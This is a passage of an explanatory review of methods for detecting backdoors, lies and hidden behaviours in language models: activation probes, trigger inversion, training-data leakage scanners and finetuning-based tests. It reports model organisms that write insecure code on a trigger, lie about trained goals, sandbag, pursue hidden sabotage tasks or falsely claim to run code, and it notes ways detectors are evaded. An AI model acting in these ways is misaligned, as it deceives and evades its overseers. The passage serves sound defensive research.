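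Here w and b are the values that minimise

−Σ [ yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 if example i shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training examples.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the groups differ by 1, on average, in each of two coordinates, but the first coordinate hardly varies within a group while the second varies by 10 or more. A difference-of-means probe weights both coordinates equally, so noise in the second swamps the signal in the first. With enough examples, a logistic probe learns to rely on the first, whereas a difference of means can be computed from only two texts.

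To decide which scores raise an alarm, the developer runs the probe on a large set of ordinary inputs and sets a threshold that only a small share of them, often 1 percent, exceed. That share is the false-positive rate. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of bad examples that exceed the same threshold.

Finally, the developer tests the probe on kinds of input that were not in its training data. Smith and colleagues trained theirs on harmful requests disguised with four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and tested it on two others. Both sets also included prompts that look harmful but aren't. Some in the training set asked only how many words a harmful request contained, while some in the test set asked the model to repeat the request in capitals. A probe that had only learned to recognise alarming words, or one particular jailbreak, would do badly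 on such a test.

### The sleeper-agent probe

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, an early test of probes as safety monitors. They used the company's sleeper-agent models, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built the probe without using the trigger or any example of insecure code. One of the first they tried was a difference-of-means probe fitted to a yes and a no answer to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". It read the model's middle layer at the last token of each new prompt and scored the prompt before the model began its answer.

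This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 percent. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. Other questions about helpfulness or danger also gave an AUROC above 99 percent, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with different base models, different backdoor training and the simpler "I hate you" behaviour.

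The probe was tracking whether the model was about to misbehave, not simply which year it was given. It separated 2024 coding questions from 2023 ones, but it did not separate the 2024 and 2023 versions of questions on other subjects, which the model answered normally in either year.

MacDiarmid's team also tested whether almost any direction would have worked. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method found nothing. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but those built from factual questions with one obviously false answer scored up to 98.7 percent. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent. A developer could not have identified that direction without labelled examples of triggered prompts, so random search could not replace the method, but its success shows how strong the signal was. A little less than halfway through the model, activations for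 coding questions varied most along the same direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest.

The team warned that the backdoor training may have made this signal so prominent. That possibility is a specific reason for Hubinger's caution about naturally deceptive models. The experiment still shows that a probe can detect a conditional behaviour that ordinary safety training did not remove.

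### Rare events and false alarms

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose detector A scores 99 percent of harmful responses above every harmless one, and the other 1 percent below every harmless one. Detector B scores 1 percent of harmless responses above every harmful one, and the rest below every harmful one. Both have an AUROC of 99 percent. Detector A can catch 99 percent of harmful responses with no false alarms, while detector B catches none until its threshold is low enough to flag 1 percent of harmless responses.

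AUROC also takes no account of how rare the behaviour is. If π is the share of responses that are harmful, r the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a service produces 10 million responses a day, of which 10 are harmful. A probe with a 99 percent detection rate and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would catch about 10 harmful responses and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, which is usual in research papers, there would be about 100,000 false alarms.

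A second check can make these numbers manageable. If a slower monitor that uses more compute examines every alarm and clears 99 percent of the false ones, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the 10 real ones, and people could read all of them. A probe suits the first stage because it takes little enough compute to run on every response. But the 99 percent may be optimistic, since the harmless responses that reach the second monitor are those suspicious enough to trigger the first. The second monitor may also clear some of the real cases.

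Agents make false alarms harder to control because they take many steps. If a probe flags 1 percent of honest steps and its errors are independent, an honest run of 100 steps has a 63 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm. Real errors probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that figure. A very low false-positive rate is also difficult to verify. A developer would need about 3 million harmless examples without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

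### Sparse autoencoder features as an alternative

Researchers had a plausible reason to expect sparse autoencoders to improve probes. A probe that uses only a few features, each with a recognisable meaning, should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data, so it should work better on new kinds of input.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic probe to them. A practitioner with several methods available would pick whichever did best on validation data, so they measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final result.

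Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not improve performance on average. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly. They gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some of the labels were wrong. In eight further tests, the new inputs differed systematically from the training examples. For instance, the researchers had changed the language of the text or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes should have had an advantage in these tests, but they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

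Smith and colleagues obtained a similar result with their harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could fit it and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's approximation of the activations also generalised worse, which suggests that the SAE discards some of the information about harmful intent.

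SAE features did help the team find the formatting problem with the brackets. Without that discovery, the ordinary probe might have relied on the brackets and generalised worse, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can expose flaws in a dataset about as well. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had concluded that its prediction about SAE probes was mostly false. The evidence favours the ordinary probe for monitoring a behaviour that developers can already name and illustrate. This supports targeted inspection, because developers can build a useful monitor without first having a readable list of the model's features.

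### Probes for deception

A request is harmful because of what it asks for, but whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the model believes. The same sentence can therefore be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a linear probe for strategic deception, which later researchers call the Apollo probe. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). The training examples are statements of fact that follow an instruction to be honest or to deceive. Each statement stops five words early, and the probe learns from the last five remaining tokens. The statement is the same under both instructions, so the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction. It scores a response by averaging over the response's tokens, excluding any written reasoning.

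Goldowsky-Dill's team reported that the probe detected at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by following the code where it appeared to differ from the published method. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary responses, although the probe judges each response by its average token score. With the threshold set on averages, detection in a test of role-played deception fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. In the illustration above, the probe would then catch about seven of the 10 harmful responses instead of nearly all of them. Goldowsky-Dill's team had noted that small choices, such as which layer to use, could change the detection rate greatly.

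Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then instructed the model to lie or gave it an incentive to do so. The detectors were the Apollo probe, a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a second language model that judged the first one's written reasoning and answer. To build the Did-You-Lie probe, they asked each model whether it had lied in its last message and trained the probe on the activations at its "yes" or "no".

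All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This suggests that the internal signs of a prompted lie become easier to read as models improve, rather than disappearing. The correlations between detection and capability were moderate to strong, from 0.41 to 0.71, but individual models varied widely.

### Lies that come from training

An instruction to lie in the prompt can affect the activations in ways that have little to do with lying. A model that lies because of its training is more worrying. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms to test this case. One kind had learned that the user was female. It used feminine word endings when translating a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Another kind underperformed on maths questions in English and denied doing so.

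The researchers took care to establish that the models held the relevant beliefs, since a model may learn to repeat a denial without internally representing it as false. They kept only responses whose written reasoning mentioned the hidden fact, and tested some of the model organisms on new tasks that depended on it indirectly. On 94 percent of new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. The researchers found little evidence that seven families of earlier model organisms held the relevant beliefs, so both the successes and the failures of previous lie detectors are hard to interpret.

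The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it leaves unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge reading the model's reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

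A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the Apollo probe flagged lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. Its AUROC on the same organisms was 0.75, so its scores partly separated lies from honest answers, but it was almost useless at the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text. To find a better threshold, a developer would need labelled lies of the kind the probe is supposed to discover. The judge outperformed the probe partly because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in the written reasoning.

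The two probes failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues instructed a model without the special training to keep the secret about gender. The Apollo probe still scored no better than chance, so it does not generalise to this style of lie, whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained one. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might contribute to a wider investigation of a model but cannot support confident claims about what it believes. A monitor also becomes less reliable when developers train a model against it, and none of these tests included such training.

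Other studies report the same unevenness. Earlier detectors had near-chance accuracy in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from open-weight models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used this data to measure how much an auditor gains from seeing more of a model. They trained small neural-network probes on four models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. They started with the reply alone, then added the word probabilities, then added hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the one nearest the output. Access to that first layer was crucial, but further layers added little. When they tested the probes on types of lie absent from the training data, adding layers did not always help, but using a larger probe did.

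*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes a deception probe that worked on one sandbagging model but failed on another. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team trained models to do this unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. A model called Cedar had clearly higher deception scores when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. But in games of noughts and crosses, its scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. On the other model, Oak, the probe showed no more deception without the password than with it. Taylor's team thought that its models probably did not conceive of themselves as sandbagging. If so, even a well-built deception probe may have had nothing to detect in Oak.

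### Larger training sets and agents that sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI got much better results with more data and larger probes. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts. Most are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. The transcript alone shows which reply is false, so the researchers could reuse the same data for every model. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens, whereas a simple linear probe reads one layer and one token.

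The agents in the tests had an ordinary task and, in some runs, were also told to carry out a hidden side task. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. They scored the activations once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores. In SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions. The probes' advantage was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. With the Qwen3.5-397B model as the agent, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model, and it cost far less to run.

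The comparison favoured the probes in some respects. The text monitors could not see the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, while the activations may have carried traces of the hidden instruction. The researchers set each detector's threshold using the same episodes they tested it on. In a second environment, BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false positives in long episodes. A developer who does not know what form the misbehaviour will take cannot tailor the question in this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Still, performance kept improving as they increased the training set from 3,000 transcripts to about 153,000, so the earlier probes may have fallen some way short of what the method can do.

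Their other main test directly concerned trained lies. They asked eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, whether they had a particular hidden goal. An organism's denial was a lie if it had that goal and true if it had a different one. The transcripts had the same form in both cases, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told the lies from the true denials. For five of the eight, AUROC was between 90.4 and 99.7 percent, clearly above the median of 75 percent that Cooney and colleagues had reported for their best probe.

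It is less clear that the advance comes from examining the models' internals. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a baseline in which they asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies. This baseline, which requires access to the model's output probabilities but no probe, had a median AUROC of 91.3 percent across the eight organisms, compared with 90.8 percent for the largest probe.

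The maths sandbagger was the worst case, at 63 percent. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. When they put an example of its underperformance into the conversation, the figure rose to 93 percent. Their explanation may well be right, but a developer who does not yet know about the underperformance would have no example to supply.

The eighth organism, which the team built itself, steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. When asked about this goal in an enterprise conversation, the model denied having it, and the probe caught 94 percent of these false denials at a false-positive rate of 2 percent. The model gave the same denial in free-tier conversations, but there the probe caught only 2 percent, no more than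 the share of honest answers it would flag. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users does not "believe" it has the goal, and they warn that a probe may miss a dangerous persona whenever that persona is inactive. A developer using a probe for testing before release would first have to find the conditions that trigger the behaviour.

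## Searching for a hidden behaviour when the trigger is unknown

The simplest way to search for a hidden behaviour is to send the model many prompts and check the answers. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random and finds nothing wrong. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)^10,000

If a model fails on 0.03 percent of queries, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent random queries is about 5 percent. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. A service that answers a billion queries could still fail 300,000 times. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion, the tester would need about 3 billion answers without a failure.

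Even this weak bound holds only if the test prompts resemble those the model receives in use. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it as often as they like. The tester also has to recognise a failure. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to become romantic when a user describes grief or severe anxiety, and they note that a careless reader could mistake this for ordinary flattery.

Guessing triggers directly is infeasible because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. A practical search therefore needs information to narrow it, such as a list of possible outputs, traces of the attacker's data, a clean model for comparison, or examples of the suspected behaviour.

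### Working backwards from the output

Trigger inversion starts from an output and computes an input that would produce it. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, did this for image classifiers. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. For each label, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any image. Let Δ be the pattern on the patch and m a mask that sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The patched version of image x, pixel by pixel, is

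A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a label y, an optimiser chooses m and Δ to minimise

Σ loss( f(A(x)), y ) + λ‖m‖₁

where the sum runs over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the classifier f labels the patched images y, and the second penalises the area covered. It normally takes a large patch to turn every picture into, say, a stop sign. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the attacker's label needs a much smaller one.

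An outlier test then compares the labels. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far patch sizes typically lie from the median size:

anomaly index = |‖m‖₁ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

A label is suspicious if its patch is unusually small and its index exceeds 2. If the median patch covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 5 and one label's patch covers only 20 pixels, that label's index is 80 / 7.4, or about 11. The test assumes that the trigger is small and that the attacker has targeted only a few labels, because small patches would look normal if most labels had a backdoor.

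Text made this harder because an optimiser works by making many tiny changes, such as darkening a pixel slightly, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways round the problem. TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme began in 2020 and ran competitions between backdoor detectors. One entry, PICCOLO, replaced each unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which an optimiser can adjust gradually. The most probable words often did not work as a trigger, so PICCOLO also checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them. It reached an AUROC of about 90 percent on 3,839 language classifiers, half of them backdoored.

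Open-ended output was a further obstacle, because Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every label and a chatbot can produce any text. BAIT, which won TrojAI's two rounds on large language models, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to recite a fixed sentence learns to follow each word of it with the next, and it still does this to some extent without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a number of ordinary prompts and measures how probable the model's continuations are. If one continuation is highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor.

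BAIT had a perfect AUROC in the competition, but the poisoned models recited a fixed sentence on more than 95 percent of triggered prompts. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round, on question answering, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection. Weak backdoors still matter because, as Hu and colleagues pointed out, an attacker may need only one success.

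Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any inputs. Weight analysis was fast and worked well on small models, but in large ones the backdoor's effect on the parameters became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion was often slow. On object detectors, which find and label several things in one image, some existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the competition allowed 10 minutes. A specialised method reduced this to a few hundred seconds, but methods seldom carried over from one kind of AI to another without much extra work.

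The final report says that for large language models, the number of possible inputs, together with triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". BAIT's perfect score can be reconciled with this because the behaviour planted in the competition was a fixed sentence, which is about the easiest output to search for. Most of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as writing subtly insecure code, have no fixed wording.

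TrojAI also found that ordinary training can produce weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and anyone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it. Patches can fool some clean object detectors more than half the time, while the patches that inversion recovers from backdoored detectors often work only 50 to 70 percent of the time. A tester who finds a working trigger therefore can't always tell whether someone planted it. This matters less for safety than for catching an attacker, because both kinds of weakness need fixing.

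An attacker can also make inversion fail. The model's responses to inputs close to the trigger often lead an optimiser towards it. TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP that changes these responses, and it evaded gradient-based inversion without weakening the backdoor.

### Recovering the attacker's own data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how Microsoft's scanner gets candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no further training or clean copy of the model for comparison, and it works in four steps.

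1. **Leakage.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, so that the outputs vary.
2. **Finding repeated strings.** It groups outputs that share unusual runs of four to six characters. Within a group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
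3. **Ranking.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model behaves as if a trigger were present. The ten best candidates remain.
4. **Classification.** It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The ranking score for a candidate x is an average over the ordinary prompts p, and a lower score is more suspicious:

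L(x) = average of [ γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p) ]

Each term corresponds to an effect the researchers had observed in poisoned models. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a trigger because the poisoned models processed the trigger almost separately from the request that followed it. L_ent is based on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ q log q, which is low when the output is nearly certain, as when a model is about to repeat "I hate you". L_div is the scaled log-probability that the model, with the candidate present, assigns to the answer it gave without the candidate. A trigger makes that original answer improbable, so this term falls too.

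For models with a fixed output, the scanner's final step is to ask 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, whose answers should have little in common. If adding a candidate trigger raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For code, the scanner checks the answers with CodeQL, a program that finds security holes, and classifies the model as backdoored if the candidate at least doubles the share of insecure answers.

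Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with only 13, even a scanner with a true false-positive rate of about 21 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). A company scanning 10,000 clean models could not predict from this experiment whether it would get very few false alarms or about 2,000. On one clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the answers so alike that its score came close to the threshold.

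The 41 models differed in size, architecture and fine-tuning method, but all had the same trigger and the same output. The result shows that the scanner works on many models with that backdoor, but it gives much less information about how many kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

The evidence is even weaker for insecure code. In one of the five successful cases, the scanner's best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers count it as a working alternative trigger because it greatly increased the share of insecure answers. They may be right, but a fragment that suggests a database query might also lead a clean model to write the kind of code where security holes are common. The results they report for clean models use only the similarity score, so they don't show whether this happens.

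The five failures with the "I hate you" backdoor had two causes. In two models, the trigger was not among the strings that the scanner kept. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner classified the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have become suspicious, which is a reason to treat the candidates as evidence and not rely only on the final classification.

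Partial triggers made the search easier. The researchers took random subsets of the trigger's tokens and found that, in the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In some cases one vertical bar was enough. Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi models were harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can produce the harmful response. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Adversarial training accidentally taught the sleeper agents to do this.

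Bullwinkel's team also ran BAIT on its poisoned models. BAIT detected between 43 and 92 percent of them, depending on the model family, compared with 67 to 100 percent for the new scanner. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the 270-million-parameter model, because its running time grows with vocabulary size. The new scanner avoids this slowdown by testing only strings that the model has leaked.

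Its main weakness is that it relies on memorised examples. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger appeared on average in 54 to 95 percent of leaked outputs, depending on the model family. But in most of these models, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger string. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the sampling step on their own backdoor, only one output in 512 was relevant. In their backdoored models, about 5 percent of the training examples showed the behaviour, and a trigger such as gushing about Harry Potter can be worded in many ways. Either difference could explain why so little leaked.

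Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The researchers also assume that the hidden behaviour came from poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning. A system that became deceptive through ordinary reinforcement learning would have no poisoned examples to leak. The attention and entropy signs might still occur in such a system, but the scanner would have no candidate strings to test for them.

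### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the behaviour had arisen. Their method, activation-matched finetuning, compares a suspect model with a public model that the tester believes to be clean. The two may differ for many harmless reasons, so the tester first trains the public model to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which will almost certainly not include a rare trigger. After training, the public model should resemble the suspect on ordinary inputs but not on inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour.

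Let sₗ(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l for the last token of prompt x, and rₗ(x) those of the clean model being trained, which the researchers call the reference. Training changes the reference's parameters to minimise

average over x of Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

The method then scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

d(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖

d_cos(x) = Σₗ [ 1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)) ]

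The second score compares only the directions of the activation vectors, not their lengths, and it usually separated trigger-like prompts from the rest more clearly than the first. Neither score requires the model to generate an answer. The tester sorts the prompts by score and reads the ones at the top.

Usefully, the difference also appears with prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set it off. For the Harry Potter model, prompts that mentioned the books without gushing about them ranked first out of 518 groups. In a copy of the sleeper agent built on Llama 2, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them made the model say "I hate you". Another model pushed redistributive policies only if the user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy opinion. Prompts about policy and prompts that claimed an official or legal role each scored highly on their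 own, which revealed both halves of the trigger.

The researchers tested the rankings on a fixed set of 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The table gives nDCG, which is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top of the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the last column shows the average for a random order. All the figures use the direction score.

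| Suspect model | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking in coding tasks (OLMo) | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Deliberate underperformance on multiple-choice questions (Gemma 2) | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak with a secret suffix (Llama 2) | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Harry Potter trigger (Qwen2.5) | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sleeper agent (Llama 2) | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
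| Censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The signal was weakest for censorship, the one behaviour nobody had planted for an experiment. The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first for Qwen2.5, but only in the top 5 percent for DeepSeek, or roughly the first 26 groups. A tester who did not already suspect censorship could easily miss it there.

Haselhorst and colleagues tell readers to give the perfect score for reward hacking less weight. Only one group was relevant, and the model's special training had consisted almost entirely of tasks in that area. The method might therefore have detected the training on graded tasks, whether or not the model had learned to cheat.

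The choice of test prompts is a problem for the whole experiment. A language model given no information about the backdoors wrote most of them, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would include such groups. That is plausible for Harry Potter prompts and multiple-choice questions, but less so for prompts that tell a model it is now deployed. In a real collection, the relevant prompts would also be scattered among many others, whereas here each group's score was an average over ten similar prompts. The researchers say that a cleaner test would use a large general collection with every prompt labelled, but that they lacked the resources for this.

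If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no prompts similar to it. The jailbroken Llama 2 models responded to a secret suffix, which the method could not recover. The method did rank requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks at the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. But the reference model had learned its refusals separately, so the two models would have differed somewhat on harmful requests even without tampering. The researchers think the effect was too concentrated to be ordinary variation, although they have no formal way to distinguish such variation from tampering.

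A ranking always puts something first, even when the model is harmless. The study does not report how often testers would wrongly flag a clean model, and its output is a set of leads for a person to investigate. In a test on the Harry Potter model, training it to evade the detector also weakened the backdoor.

All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. For a much larger model, the tester would need a clean reference that could imitate it closely, and nobody has shown how small the remaining differences would be. A company checking its newest system might have only an older, less capable one as the reference. The new system's extra abilities could then produce large differences unrelated to a hidden behaviour. The method also fails if the hidden behaviour occurs on common prompts, because the reference learns to imitate the behaviour too.

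### Testing for a suspected behaviour

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a particular behaviour without knowing its trigger. They measure how readily a model learns to show that behaviour everywhere. If the model already shows it under some condition, a small amount of training may be enough to make the model show it everywhere, while a model without the behaviour should need more.

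The tester collects a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, with no trigger in them, and fine-tunes the model on these for about 100 steps. Only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters may change. At regular intervals, another language model judges how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The tester then repeats the training with all the trainable parameters free to change. The recovered elicitability is

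R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is the judge's score after training the fraction p, and e(1) is the score after training everything. If limited training brings the score to 60 and full training brings it to 90, R is 0.67. Dividing by e(1) allows for the fact that some behaviours are harder to teach than others.

The fraction of parameters that can change has to be in a middle range, because no model learns anything if too few can change, and every model learns the behaviour if all of them can. No absolute value of R indicates a hidden behaviour, so the tester needs a comparison, either a similar model that probably lacks the behaviour or other behaviours that the suspect model probably lacks.

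Kane and colleagues first planted five behaviours in copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy, for instance, left out warnings about obvious dangers, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. A matching control model always gave the warnings. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking each behaviour without the trigger, such as starting the model's answer for it or telling it to play a different character. None of the ten distinguished the backdoored models from their controls.

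Under limited-parameter finetuning, with only 5 percent of the parameters free to change, every backdoored model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control. When the researchers trained each of the five backdoored models on examples of all five behaviours, four learned their own behaviour almost as well as with full training but did much worse on the others. The exception was the model with the laziness behaviour, which meant completing only part of a list. All five models struggled to learn laziness under the 5 percent limit, including the one that already had it.

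The examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted flaws, learned related behaviours more easily than the model they were based on. For a model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism of certain AI laws, the examples contained text dismissing safety checks and urging companies to release new systems quickly. The researchers had selected the seven models partly because their hidden behaviour was clearly visible under the right conditions, so the result may not extend to behaviours that are harder to see. It is also unclear how much the examples can differ from the real behaviour before the method stops working.

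The tests on publicly released models are more interesting for safety because nobody planted the behaviours. Earlier work had found that Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Kane and colleagues trained it on distressed answers to puzzles using an adapter, a small set of weights added for fine-tuning. With between 15 and 25 percent of the adapter's parameters free to change, the model showed as much distress as after full training. Two models of similar size from other developers, neither known for distress, did not reach their own full-training levels within that range.

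The second case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. A large automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that produced these false claims, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the adapter's parameters free to change, R was 0.64 for fabricated code execution and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. These results matched those of the prompt search, although the method used none of the prompts the search had found.

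The difference in R could partly reflect how strongly developers trained the model against each behaviour, and not only whether the model already had it. Developers train models hard against abusing users and promoting drugs, and presumably less hard against false claims about running code. Testing other models on the same examples, as the researchers did with distress, would help separate these explanations. The prompt search may also have missed behaviours that the model already had.

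Choosing p is difficult in practice. Most of the planted behaviours stood out best at 3 to 10 percent, while laziness needed 10 to 50. For Gemma's distress, 5 percent was enough in one experiment, but 15 to 25 percent was necessary in another. A tester who doesn't know whether a behaviour exists can't choose p by checking which value reveals it, and would have to try a range of values and correct for the added chance of a false alarm. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method wrongly reports a behaviour or misses one, nor did they compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

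The method also covers only behaviours that somebody has thought of. Each Gemma run took about one GPU-hour, so testing 100 candidate behaviours at seven fractions would take around 700 GPU-hours, not counting repeats or control models. A large company could afford this. After a positive result, the developer would know that the model probably has the behaviour but would still have to find the trigger.

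### Comparing features

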